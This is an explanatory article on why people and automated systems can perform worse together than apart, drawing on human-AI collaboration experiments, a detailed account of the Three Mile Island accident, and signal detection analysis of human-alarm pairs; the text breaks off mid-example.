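# Human-machine interaction failures: why a person and a machine can do worse together than apart, and what Three Mile Island shows

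## What it means for a pair to do worse than its parts

A human-machine interaction failure is a bad result caused by how a person and an automated system work together, even when the person is competent and the system is working properly. Engineers and psychologists study these failures in the field of human factors, which began with aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms and now also covers medicine, driving and work with artificial intelligence (AI). One of its standard cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. A person and an automated system working on the same task form a pair, which is judged by its joint result.

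In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), online workers each judged whether 30 reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Some worked unaided, while others saw an AI's verdict beside each review and could accept or reject it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports scores of 73% for the AI alone, 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. People scored 14 percentage points higher with the AI than without it, but they would have scored higher still by accepting every verdict.

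The AI was a mock-up. The researchers fixed its answers so that every participant saw 22 right and 8 wrong, but told participants it was 90% accurate. Seven of the eight errors were on two kinds of review: very short ones and those with more than three exclamation marks. The 69% probably comes from participants who also saw short notes on how badly the AI did on those two kinds, since Cabrera and colleagues report that this group beat unaided people by between 6 and 22 points. Participants who saw the verdicts without the notes did not do statistically reliably better than unaided people, so 69% may overstate how well people do with the verdicts alone. With about 25 people in each group, the four-point gap is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

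### Below the better one, or below both

People use "worse together" for two different claims. In the weak form, the pair falls below its better member. In the strong form, it falls below both. Let H be the score of the person alone, M the score of the machine alone and P the score of the pair:

- Augmentation means that P > H: the pair does better than the person alone.
- Synergy means that P > max(H, M): the pair does better than the person alone and better than the machine alone.
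- The weak form of the claim is P < max(H, M), or negative synergy.
- The strong form is P < min(H, M).

The fake-review pair scored 14 points higher than the person alone (its augmentation) and 4 points lower than the AI alone (its synergy, which is negative), so it is a case of the weak form only. People spotted fakes better with the AI's help, so the result contradicts the claim that AI makes them worse at it.

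Sometimes the person is the better member of the pair. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues include in their collection, an AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. People writing alone earned 5.8 out of 7 for quality, the AI alone 4.7 and the pair 5.5. This is the weak form again, but here the person would have done better without the machine. Some pairs do achieve synergy. When Cabrera and colleagues ran their experiment with photographs of birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81% and the pair 90%.

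*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example of the strong form. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The pair therefore did worse than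 the chatbot alone and worse than people without it, although those people could use a search engine, so the second comparison is strictly between two kinds of help.

The same experiment shows only the weak form when the question is what to do. The chatbots alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, with no reliable difference between users and the control group. The same pair can therefore show the strong form on one question and the weak form on another, so anyone judging a pair needs to name the task and the measure.

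The strong form is less common. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the average pair does better than the person alone but worse than the better of the person and the machine working alone. The same is true in the update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*.

Researchers use these terms differently, which causes some of the confusion. Vaccaro and colleagues reserve "negative synergy" for the strong form, whereas the definition above applies it to any pair that does worse than its better member. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports "synergy" of 16 to 24 percentage points, but it compares the pair with the person alone, so the gain is augmentation. It helps to check the baseline behind each result before comparing them.

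The weak form means that one member working alone would have scored higher on the chosen measure, but it doesn't always mean that the person should be removed. Accuracy counts trivial and disastrous errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth keeping because they catch rare errors with serious consequences. Where law or safety rules out full automation, augmentation may be more useful to measure. The strong form is harder to justify, because removing either member would improve the result on the chosen measure.

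### Why two good checks do not make a very good one

Adding a second competent check looks as if it could only help, and there is a familiar sum behind that intuition. Suppose an inspector misses 10% of faults and a machine also misses 10%. If one catch is enough to stop a fault, a fault gets through only when both miss it:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Two checks that each catch 90% would together catch 99%. In full, however, the share of faults that gets past both is

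P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine has missed).

The redundancy calculation uses 10% as its second figure, which was measured when the person worked alone on all the faults. It applies to the pair only if the two checks fail independently and neither changes its behaviour because the other exists.

If the two checks are independent, a fault the machine has missed is no harder for the person to catch than any other. Often it will be harder. A hairline crack in poor light, for example, is difficult for both a camera and an eye to detect. If each check misses 10% of faults and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. This is 1% when ρ is zero and 3.7% when ρ is 0.3. When ρ is 1, both miss exactly the same faults, so the share is 10% and the second check adds nothing. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026)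 describes members with highly correlated errors as sharing "blind spots". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out another source of correlation in expert work: the person and the machine may both have learned from the same literature and data, and may hold the same conventional assumptions.

The assumption about behaviour can fail even when the errors have nothing in common. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. In one condition, people worked alone. In the other, they double-checked the marks of a robot that appeared to have inspected the boards first. The robot made no errors until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five of the 96 defects. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, compared with 3.30 for people checking after the robot.

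The robot missed 5.2% of defects. People working alone missed 15.4% of the five defects it missed, so about 0.8% of all defects should have slipped past both. People paired with the robot missed 34% of the five, and about 1.8% slipped past. Both groups faced the same five defects, so the difficulty of the defects cannot explain the difference. People paired with the robot also uncovered about as much of each board as those working alone and took about as long. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they looked less attentively. The evidence is too thin to assume the same doubling in a factory, because the sample was small and the p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test.

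If people left the robot's correct marks in place, the circuit-board pair found about 98% of the defects, compared with 95% for the robot alone and roughly 80% for people alone. This is synergy, but the pair still found fewer defects than the redundancy sum predicted. An assessor who relies on that sum can therefore overstate the safety of an arrangement, even one that is worth having.

The joint result can also change while the machine and the kind of user stay the same. In the bird experiment, Cabrera and colleagues included some woodpeckers on which the AI was right only one time in five. People who saw its answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI. A third group saw the same answers with a line of text about how often the AI confused the two species, and they did as well as the unaided group. Separate accuracy scores for the person and the AI could not have predicted this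 difference, because it came from what people knew about the AI.

Something similar happened with the medical chatbots, where Bean and colleagues could trace the losses through the conversations. The chatbots named a relevant condition in well over 90% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with users. Users often left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which roughly a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The three models are old by now, and a newer one may well question its user better. But the exchange of information is still a separate part of the system, and tests of the person or the machine alone don't measure how often it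 fails.

### When the machine acts and the person watches

In most of these experiments, the machine advises and the person gives the final answer. In a power station, an aircraft or a modern car, the machine does much of the work itself, and describing what goes wrong takes a few more terms.

- An operator is the person who runs a machine or watches over it and can act on it, such as the driver of a car.
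- Automation is equipment or software that carries out a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off is automation.
- Supervisory control is an arrangement in which the machine does the routine work while a person watches it and steps in. With cruise control on, the car holds its speed and the driver looks out for the lorry braking ahead.
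- An alarm is a signal that a machine gives when something it measures crosses a set limit, as a smoke detector does.
- A mode is a state of the machine that determines what a given command or reading means. With caps lock on, the same keys type different characters.
- An override is an action by which the person replaces the machine's decision, or the machine replaces the person's. A passenger who presses "open" while the lift doors are closing overrides the lift.

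Caps lock also makes a tidy miniature of the whole problem. The keyboard works, the typist knows the password, and the login fails.

Anyone designing or judging a human-machine pair should first test the person, the machine and the pair on the same task, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, as Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The designer then decides which parts of the task go to the person and which to the machine, a step called function allocation, and next designs the indicators, alarms and modes by which the person follows what the machine is doing. After that, the designer has to settle who can override whom, and how several people and machines will coordinate. Keeping the supervisor attentive and skilled and making clear who answers for the result are tasks that last as long as the system runs.

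## The accident at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. Pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The crew thought the system was too full rather than leaking, so they cut the flow from the pumps to a trickle, and over the next few hours part of the reactor's core melted.

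The plant ran under supervisory control, meaning that its protective systems acted automatically but the shift crew could overrule them. Four people were on shift: William Zewe, the shift supervisor; Fred Scheimann, the foreman; and the operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. All four were licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors.

### The parts of the plant that matter

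The core is the part of the reactor where uranium fuel gives off heat. It sits in a steel vessel full of water, which pumps circulate through a closed cooling loop. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply of water, producing steam that turns the turbine. Stopping the nuclear reaction takes seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat, at first about 6% as much as before the shutdown. The core must therefore stay covered with water even after the reactor shuts down.

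The loop's water is far hotter than water in a kettle, but it stays liquid because a tank called the pressurizer keeps it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch, nearly 150 times the pressure of the air. The tank is connected to the loop and holds water in its lower part and steam in its upper part. When the loop's water warms and expands, some of it moves into the tank and compresses the steam, which acts as a cushion because it compresses far more easily than water. Heaters in the tank raise the pressure, and a spray of cool water lowers it.

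The plant had a gauge for the water level in the pressurizer but no instrument for the level over the core. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so no such instrument was needed. Crews relied on the pressurizer gauge instead. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, they learned from manuals, training and the simulator that if the pressurizer held enough water, the core must be covered. They also learned that pressure and water level rise and fall together.

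The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer and opens when the pressure gets too high, letting steam out through a drain pipe into a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. If the relief valve sticks open, the crew can close the block valve on the same line. Emergency injection is a set of high-pressure pumps that start automatically when pressure in the loop falls too far. On the morning of the accident, two of them delivered about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute, and the crew could slow or stop them.

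### The first two and a half hours

The accident began outside the nuclear part of the plant. At 36 seconds past four, the pumps that supplied the steam generators began to stop, probably because water had leaked into the air system that worked some nearby valves. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The loop could no longer lose heat as fast, so its water warmed, expanded and compressed the steam in the pressurizer, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. The protective equipment had worked as designed, without help from the crew.

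Pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at about 4:00:49, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the crew took the valve to be shut, but it meant only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. They were also facing a cascade of alarms. They first started a pump to add water, which was correct because the loop's water shrinks as it cools after a shutdown.

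The level in the pressurizer dropped at first, then began to rise 48 seconds into the accident. Three backup pumps had started to supply the steam generators, and an operator saw that they were running. He missed two lights, one of them under a maintenance tag, showing that closed valves were blocking the pumps' water. By about 4:02:20 the steam generators had boiled dry. The loop's water could no longer lose its heat through them, so it warmed and expanded again, and the level rose further.

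At about 4:02:40 pressure dropped sharply and emergency injection started. This was the right response to a leak, but the crew did not think they had one. They saw the level still climbing, and at about 4:05 Frederick shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he thought the fast-rising level meant too much water was being injected and the system would soon be completely full. The low pressure suggested a leak, but the crew gave it less weight than the level.

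About a minute later, the water in the loop began to boil. Steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, and the crew took the higher level as further evidence that the loop held too much water. They began draining some through a pipe called the let-down line. The loop was now losing water through two openings and getting little back.

At about 4:08 someone noticed that the steam generators were still getting no water. Faust found the two closed valves and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the crew another fault to puzzle over while the relief valve kept leaking.

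More signs of the leak soon appeared. At 4:11 an alarm showed high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the containment building. At 4:15 a safety disc on the drain tank burst and more water spilled out. At 4:20 detectors registered more neutrons than normal because there was less water between them and the core. Around this time Frederick learned that the sump held more than six feet of water. He did not know where it had come from and thought it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the two pumps that were sending it to another building. Both were off by about 4:39. This was a sensible precaution, but the source of the water remained unexplained.

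The temperature of the drain pipe was a more direct clue. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F (93°C) was a sign that the relief valve was open, and Zewe recalled readings of around 230°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F even before the accident, and the valve had certainly opened at the start, so he attributed the reading to leftover heat. Recorded data show that the pipe reached 285°F. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, lists three occasions on which an operator noticed the heat, at about 25, 40 and 80 minutes, and says the crew explained it the same way each time. That explanation was reasonable at 25 minutes, but by 80 minutes the pipe would have had more than an hour to cool if the valve had closed.

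George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. He found the pressurizer level at the top of its scale while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen.

Shortly after 5:00, the four pumps that drove water around the loop began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water. The crew feared damage to the pumps or pipes and, following their training, stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. Nothing then forced water through the core, and as the loop kept losing water, the level fell below the top of the core. The metal tubes around the fuel grew so hot that they reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. By about 6:00, at least a few tubes had burst, and radiation alarms were sounding in the containment building.

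At 6:22 the crew closed the block valve, stopping a leak that had lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes. Accounts differ about who thought of closing it. The crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour, for reasons that remain unexplained. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water.

### Why the level rose while the water ran out

Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure is lower. As the open valve let the pressure fall, the loop's water began to boil in the reactor and the pipes. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed liquid out of the loop. The liquid could only go into the pressurizer, where steam was escaping through the open valve at the top. Similarly, when a person opens a shaken bottle of lemonade, bubbles form all through the liquid and it climbs the neck, although the bottle holds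 no more lemonade than before.

A short piece of bookkeeping shows what the gauge could and could not reveal. Let V be the fixed volume of the loop and reactor vessel, W the total volume of liquid water in the system and S the volume of steam in the loop. The loop holds V − S of liquid, and the rest is in the pressurizer:

water in the pressurizer = W − (V − S) = W − V + S

In normal operation there is no steam in the loop, so S is zero, the level rises and falls with W, and the crew's rule works. Once the water in the loop boils, S grows. If 10 units of water leak away while 15 units of steam form in the loop, the pressurizer gains 5 units and the gauge goes up. The gauge may still measure the pressurizer level correctly, but the crew can no longer use that level to infer how much water is in the core.

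By the commission's timings, the loop began to boil about a minute after Frederick cut the injection. Until then, the pressurizer level had risen because the crew's own pump was adding water faster than the valve released it, the loop's water was warming and expanding, and emergency injection was adding still more. At 4:05, the crew were therefore partly right: the pressurizer was filling because water was going in, but they were wrong to conclude that nothing was leaking out. About a minute later, once the loop was boiling, the high level was more a sign of water loss than of water being added.

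The operators feared the system "going solid", which means filling completely with water, pressurizer included. A solid system has no steam cushion, so a small expansion of the water causes a large jump in pressure. This makes the pressure hard to control and might damage the equipment. Devanney describes operators being drilled repeatedly never to let it happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow adds in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that a plant takes a long time to restart after going solid, and the utility has to buy electricity in the meantime. Going solid was a real danger, but a smaller one than uncovering the core, which stays under water in a solid system.

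### What would have happened with the pumps left on

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission found that the crew had cut emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. It concluded without qualification that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the flow alone, even with the relief valve stuck open. A separate staff analysis, *Alternative Event Sequences*, considers how the accident might have gone if certain further events had occurred.

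A rough check of the flow rates supports the finding. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the relief valve and the let-down line, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The total was more than a third of the cooling system's capacity. Lochbaum gives a much higher rate of about 700 gallons a minute through the valve and more than 100 through the let-down line. Flow through an opening changes as the pressure falls and water turns to steam, which may explain some of the gap. Adding 1,000 gallons a minute would have more than replaced the loss at either rate. This calculation leaves out a good deal, including how the pumps' output varies with pressure, but it shows that the commission's conclusion doesn't depend on a small margin.

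The damage was worse than investigators could tell in 1979, when nobody could look inside the vessel. The President's Commission estimated that the metal tubes had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, and that temperatures may have passed 4,000°F (2,200°C) in the top 30 to 40% of the core. It cited an NRC study that estimated that between zero and a few tons of fuel had turned liquid. It also cited an analysis by Argonne National Laboratory, which considered the process behind this estimate unlikely to have occurred.

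Workers took the top off the vessel in July 1984 and began removing fuel in October 1985. The NRC now says the reactor "partially melted down", and Lochbaum describes molten fuel flowing like lava and pooling in the bottom of the vessel. The reactor never produced power again. Little radioactivity reached the public. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

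### The dispute over causes

Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators. Perrow reports that, at a press conference two months after the accident, the company said one valve had failed, the plant had a planned way of dealing with such a failure, and the accident happened because the operators did not follow the correct procedures. The British energy secretary attributed the accident to "stupid errors".

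The President's Commission agrees that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on, but objects that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident". It leaves unexplained why licensed operators turned down the system that was saving the reactor. The commission points to poor training, confusing procedures, a control room badly suited to emergencies and a failure to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents. It attributes these shortcomings to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC.

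The NRC's inquiry hired the Essex Corporation, a human-factors firm, to look into the same question. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-scale copy of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through what they had done in the first 150 minutes. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, they accept that operator error was a significant cause, but conclude that the errors "were not due to operator deficiencies". They attribute them to the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Nobody had worked out what the operators were supposed to do in an emergency. The instruments, training and procedures called for conflicting actions, so the crew could not follow all of them.

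This is persuasive, though "not due to operator deficiencies" is stronger than a study of one crew can establish. Malone and colleagues found many faults in the control room, but they did not test a second crew on the same accident in a better control room. The falling pressure was on display, and a crew that trusted it might have left the pumps running. The best evidence that the problem went beyond four individuals is that other people had similar trouble. A different crew, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977. The President's Commission found that the managers and engineers who arrived at Three Mile Island during the morning also had trouble working out what was wrong. Replacing the operators is unlikely to prevent an error that different people make with similar equipment.

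Perrow rejects both explanations, because each implies that somebody could have prevented the accident. In his 1981 article he calls it a "normal accident". He means that certain systems are bound to have such accidents however well people design and run them, not that the accidents are frequent.

*Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explains two properties that make a system prone to normal accidents. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. The steam generators at Three Mile Island were tightly coupled. They could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other designs, so a fault in one part of the plant reached the next before anyone had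 time to think.

In Perrow's account, several small failures combine in a way that nobody has planned for. The operators have never seen this combination, so they explain each strange reading by something familiar. This is often sensible, because instruments do fail, and some were failing that morning. Their decisions count as errors only once somebody understands the accident. One member of the President's Commission noted that the crew had to decide whether to cut injection before they could know that cutting it was wrong.

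Perrow uses the term "negative synergy" for failures that multiply each other's harm, and says that minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand. This is different from a person and a machine doing worse together than the better of the two would do alone.

If Perrow is right, more safety equipment will not solve the problem, because it also adds parts that can interact. Some events after the accident support him. A few months later, a crew at another plant followed new instructions to keep injection running, which proved dangerous, and the instructions were revised to be closer to the old ones. A Babcock & Wilcox official was also reluctant to recommend a gauge for the water over the core, saying it would make other problems worse.

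The sociologist Andrew Hopkins replies in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to identify which ones, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) contrasts Perrow's technological explanation of his central example with an alternative approach to major accidents.

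The complaint about definitions has merit, because without a way to measure complexity and coupling, any accident in a complicated plant can be taken as support for the theory, and a long run without one can be dismissed as luck. Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in US nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and predicted about 16 more in the next five years. That prediction is hard to check because he gives no threshold for a near accident. The NRC still lists Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, although far worse ones followed abroad, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

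This accident also fits badly with Perrow's claim that normal accidents are unanticipated, because people had anticipated a good deal of it. The President's Commission cites a 1974 study for the government, which showed that small leaks were much more likely than the large ones regulators planned for and could have the same consequences. From the study's figures, the commission estimated that the industry should have expected an accident like this one within the 400 reactor-years it had already run. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer had also asked for clear instructions on injection 13 months before the accident. Perrow answers that the NRC received about 2,000 incident reports a year, and that the important warning stands out only afterwards. That explains how a warning gets lost, but it doesn't show that nobody could have acted on it.

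The President's Commission and Perrow both considered such an accident inevitable, but in different senses. The Commission was convinced that it was "eventually inevitable" only given the deficiencies it had listed, and thought that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. Perrow thought that such an accident would remain inevitable even after those improvements, and that the real choice is whether to have such plants at all.

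For someone designing oversight, the commission's explanation is the best supported of the three. Blaming the operators identifies the action that caused the damage but does little to help prevent the next crew from repeating it. Perrow is convincing on why the crew could not work out what was happening, but less convincing on whether anyone could have prevented the damage. The pumps were already supplying the water the core needed when the crew intervened, so protecting the core did not require a correct diagnosis.

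### How well the case fits

The comparison with the machine alone is unusually clear. The core partly melted after the crew intervened, but the commission found that it would have come through undamaged if they had left the automatic injection alone. The pair therefore did worse than one of its members at keeping the core intact, which is the weak form of the claim, as in the fake-review experiment.

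The strong form needs a score for the crew alone, but there isn't one, because people cannot cool a reactor by hand. The nearest equivalent is a crew with the same pumps but no automatic start, who would have had to decide for themselves to switch on emergency injection. The crew at Three Mile Island thought the system was overfull, so they would probably have left the pumps off. If so, the crew alone would have done no better than the pair, and the accident is not an example of the strong form. This is a guess, because the plant never ran without the automatic start.

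"The machine alone" here means only emergency injection during this leak, not the whole plant running without people. The relief valve was part of the machine too, and it failed. No automatic system closed the block valve, so with the pumps on and nobody in the control room, water would have kept pouring into the containment building. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, but not that the plant would have recovered without people.

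The accident was only partly a failure of human-machine interaction. That part was the decision at 4:05, when the crew overrode working injection pumps because they were following a rule about the pressurizer level. The rule held in normal running but did not cover this situation. Inadequate training and a faulty valve also contributed. The crew held licences, and Malone and colleagues found that the utility's training programme fully complied with government standards, but it had not prepared them for this kind of accident. A better-prepared crew might have left the pumps on, and if the valve had closed properly, they would have faced only a routine shutdown.

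One accident cannot show how often crews make things worse. Engineers study Three Mile Island because it went badly, and there are no inquiry reports on the times a crew steps in and the plant recovers. According to Lochbaum, problems in the same water supply had already shut this reactor down 12 times in its first year, including three times on one day in December 1978, and none of those shutdowns destroyed the core.

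## How combining two good judgements can lower accuracy

At Three Mile Island, the crew had two conflicting judgements. The automatic start of emergency injection suggested a leak, while their reading of the pressurizer level suggested that the system was overfull. Anyone who works with an alarm or an AI adviser faces a milder version of this problem, and combining two good judgements can produce one that is less accurate than either.

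Suppose two inspectors each catch 90% of faulty parts and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, their errors are independent, and the factory scraps any part that either of them rejects. If 100 of 1,000 parts are faulty, one inspector working alone makes 100 errors, missing 10 faulty parts and scrapping 90 good ones. Together, the two inspectors miss only one faulty part but scrap 171 good ones, so their accuracy is about 83%, compared with 90% for either alone. The factory may still prefer this arrangement if a missed fault costs far more than a scrapped part. The redundancy calculation counts only missed faults, so it doesn't show the increase in scrapped good parts.

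### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, distinguishes between missing a real event and reporting one that didn't happen. A person or machine acting as a detector takes a reading, such as the amount of smoke in the air, and reports an event when the reading passes a threshold. Burnt toast sometimes makes more smoke than a small fire, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. A report of a real event is a hit, and a report when nothing is wrong is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. A high hit rate alone therefore doesn't show that a detector is accurate, because a smoke detector that sounds constantly also detects every fire.

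Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", measures how well a detector tells real events from noise, whatever its threshold. In the standard model, the readings from real events and the readings from noise form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′. It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A detector with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2. If an engineer raises its threshold until it catches only 50% of events, false alarms fall to about 2% and d′ is still 2. When half the cases are real events and the threshold is not biased towards either answer, a detector is right 69% of the time with a d′ of 1, 84% with a d′ of 2 and 93% with a d′ of 3.

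### The best a pair can do

Suppose two detectors pass on their full readings, their random errors are independent, and somebody multiplies each reading by that detector's sensitivity before adding them up. A real event then shifts the total by d′₁² + d′₂², and the total has a standard deviation of √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives the combined sensitivity:

√(d′₁² + d′₂²)

No other way of combining the readings does better. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) takes this limit from a 1964 paper by Pollack and Madans. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 can reach a d′ of 1.41 together, which raises accuracy from 69% to 76%.

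Shared errors usually lower the highest d′ that two detectors can reach together. If their errors have a correlation of r, this maximum is √((d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r·d′₁·d′₂)/(1 − r²)). With r at 0.5, two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 reach only 1.15 together. At the same correlation, a detector with a d′ of 1 adds nothing to one with a d′ of 2, because the formula gives exactly 2.

Most alarms don't pass on their readings. They sound or stay silent, so the person can't tell a reading just over the threshold from one far above it. The best response is to keep two thresholds, accepting weaker evidence after an alarm and demanding stronger evidence after silence. Suppose the person and the alarm both have a d′ of 1 and half of the cases are real. The alarm catches 69% of real events, and the person, now readier to agree, confirms 90% of those. Of the 31% that the alarm misses, the person still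 catches 38%. The pair's hit rate is

0.69 × 0.90 + 0.31 × 0.38 = 0.74

By the same arithmetic, false alarms fall from 31% to 26%. The combined d′ is about 1.3, below the 1.41 possible with full readings.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated this best result for many combinations and fitted an approximation, in which H stands for the human and A for the alarm:

√(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3·d′H·d′A)

When the person and the alarm both have a d′ of 1, it gives √1.7, or about 1.3. When the person has a d′ of 1 and the alarm has a d′ of 2, the full calculation gives about 2.06 and the approximation 2.10. Even the best use of the person's judgement therefore raises accuracy by less than one percentage point over the alarm alone. A pair gains most when its members are about equally sensitive.

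The approximation fails when one member is much weaker than the other. If the weaker d′ is less than 0.3 times the stronger, the formula gives the pair a lower d′ than its better member. That cannot be the best possible result, because the person could always ignore the weaker source. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* notes that the approximation also assumes the alarm's own threshold suits the pair.

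Sorkin and Woods (1985) write in *Systems with Human Monitors* that designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Their analysis shows that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the person monitoring it together.

Suppose a person checks only when an alarm sounds, both have a d′ of 2, their errors are independent and half of the cases are real. With a neutral threshold, the alarm alone is right 84% of the time. The pair catches 71% of real events, since both must respond, and raises false alarms in 2.5% of quiet cases. Its accuracy is also 84%, so adding the person doesn't improve accuracy. Lowering the alarm's threshold until it catches 98% of events makes it sound in half of the quiet cases. The alarm's own accuracy falls to 74%, but the pair's rises to 87%, because the person can reject false alarms but never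 sees events that the alarm misses.

But the person must now check 50% of quiet cases instead of 16%. A busy operator may check them less carefully, and Sorkin and Woods advise considering the operator's workload when setting the alarm.

### Too much trust, or too little

These ceilings assume that the person gives the alarm the weight it deserves. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by how far the person shifts their decision threshold between when the alarm sounds and when it is silent, compared with how far the alarm's quality warrants. The table applies their model to three pairs. It shows the percentage of correct answers when half of the cases are real events and the alarm is as likely to miss an event as to sound when there is none.

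| Pair | Ignores the alarm | Half the warranted shift | Warranted shift | Three times the warranted shift | Always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, alarm 1 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Person 1, alarm 2 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Person 2, alarm 1 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 69.1 |

A person who is less accurate than the alarm can do worse than the alarm alone by trusting it too little. Making half the warranted shift gives 82.3% accuracy, better than the person alone but worse than the alarm alone. When the person is more accurate, the danger is trusting the alarm too much. Making three times the warranted shift gives 81.1%, compared with 84.1% for ignoring the alarm. The risk is much smaller when the two are equally accurate, because there is no better member for the pair to fall below. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to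 make both mistakes, giving good alarms too little weight and worthless ones too much.

If the person settles every disagreement with an alarm by tossing a coin, the pair's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies. A person at 69% and an alarm at 84% would therefore score about 77% together, still less than the alarm alone. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with seven rules for combining a person's judgement with an aid's. When the aid was right 93% of the time, people's sensitivity came closest to that of someone who defers to the aid on a randomly chosen 93% of occasions.

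In the table, misplaced trust lowers the pair's accuracy towards that of its weaker member but never below it, so it produces only the weak form of "worse together". The two inspectors did worse together than either did alone, but they followed a crude rule. It seems reasonable to hope that a sensible rule, applied to honestly reported probabilities instead of verdicts, would avoid that.

### No rule is safe for every pair

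Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that combining the judgements of calibrated forecasters can lower accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use, for example if they forecast the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

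In this example, A and B, the two members of a pair, each forecast the probability of "yes" for 15 yes-or-no questions. The last two columns give two possible sets of answers.

| A's forecast | B's forecast | Questions | Number of "yes" answers, first set | Number of "yes" answers, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

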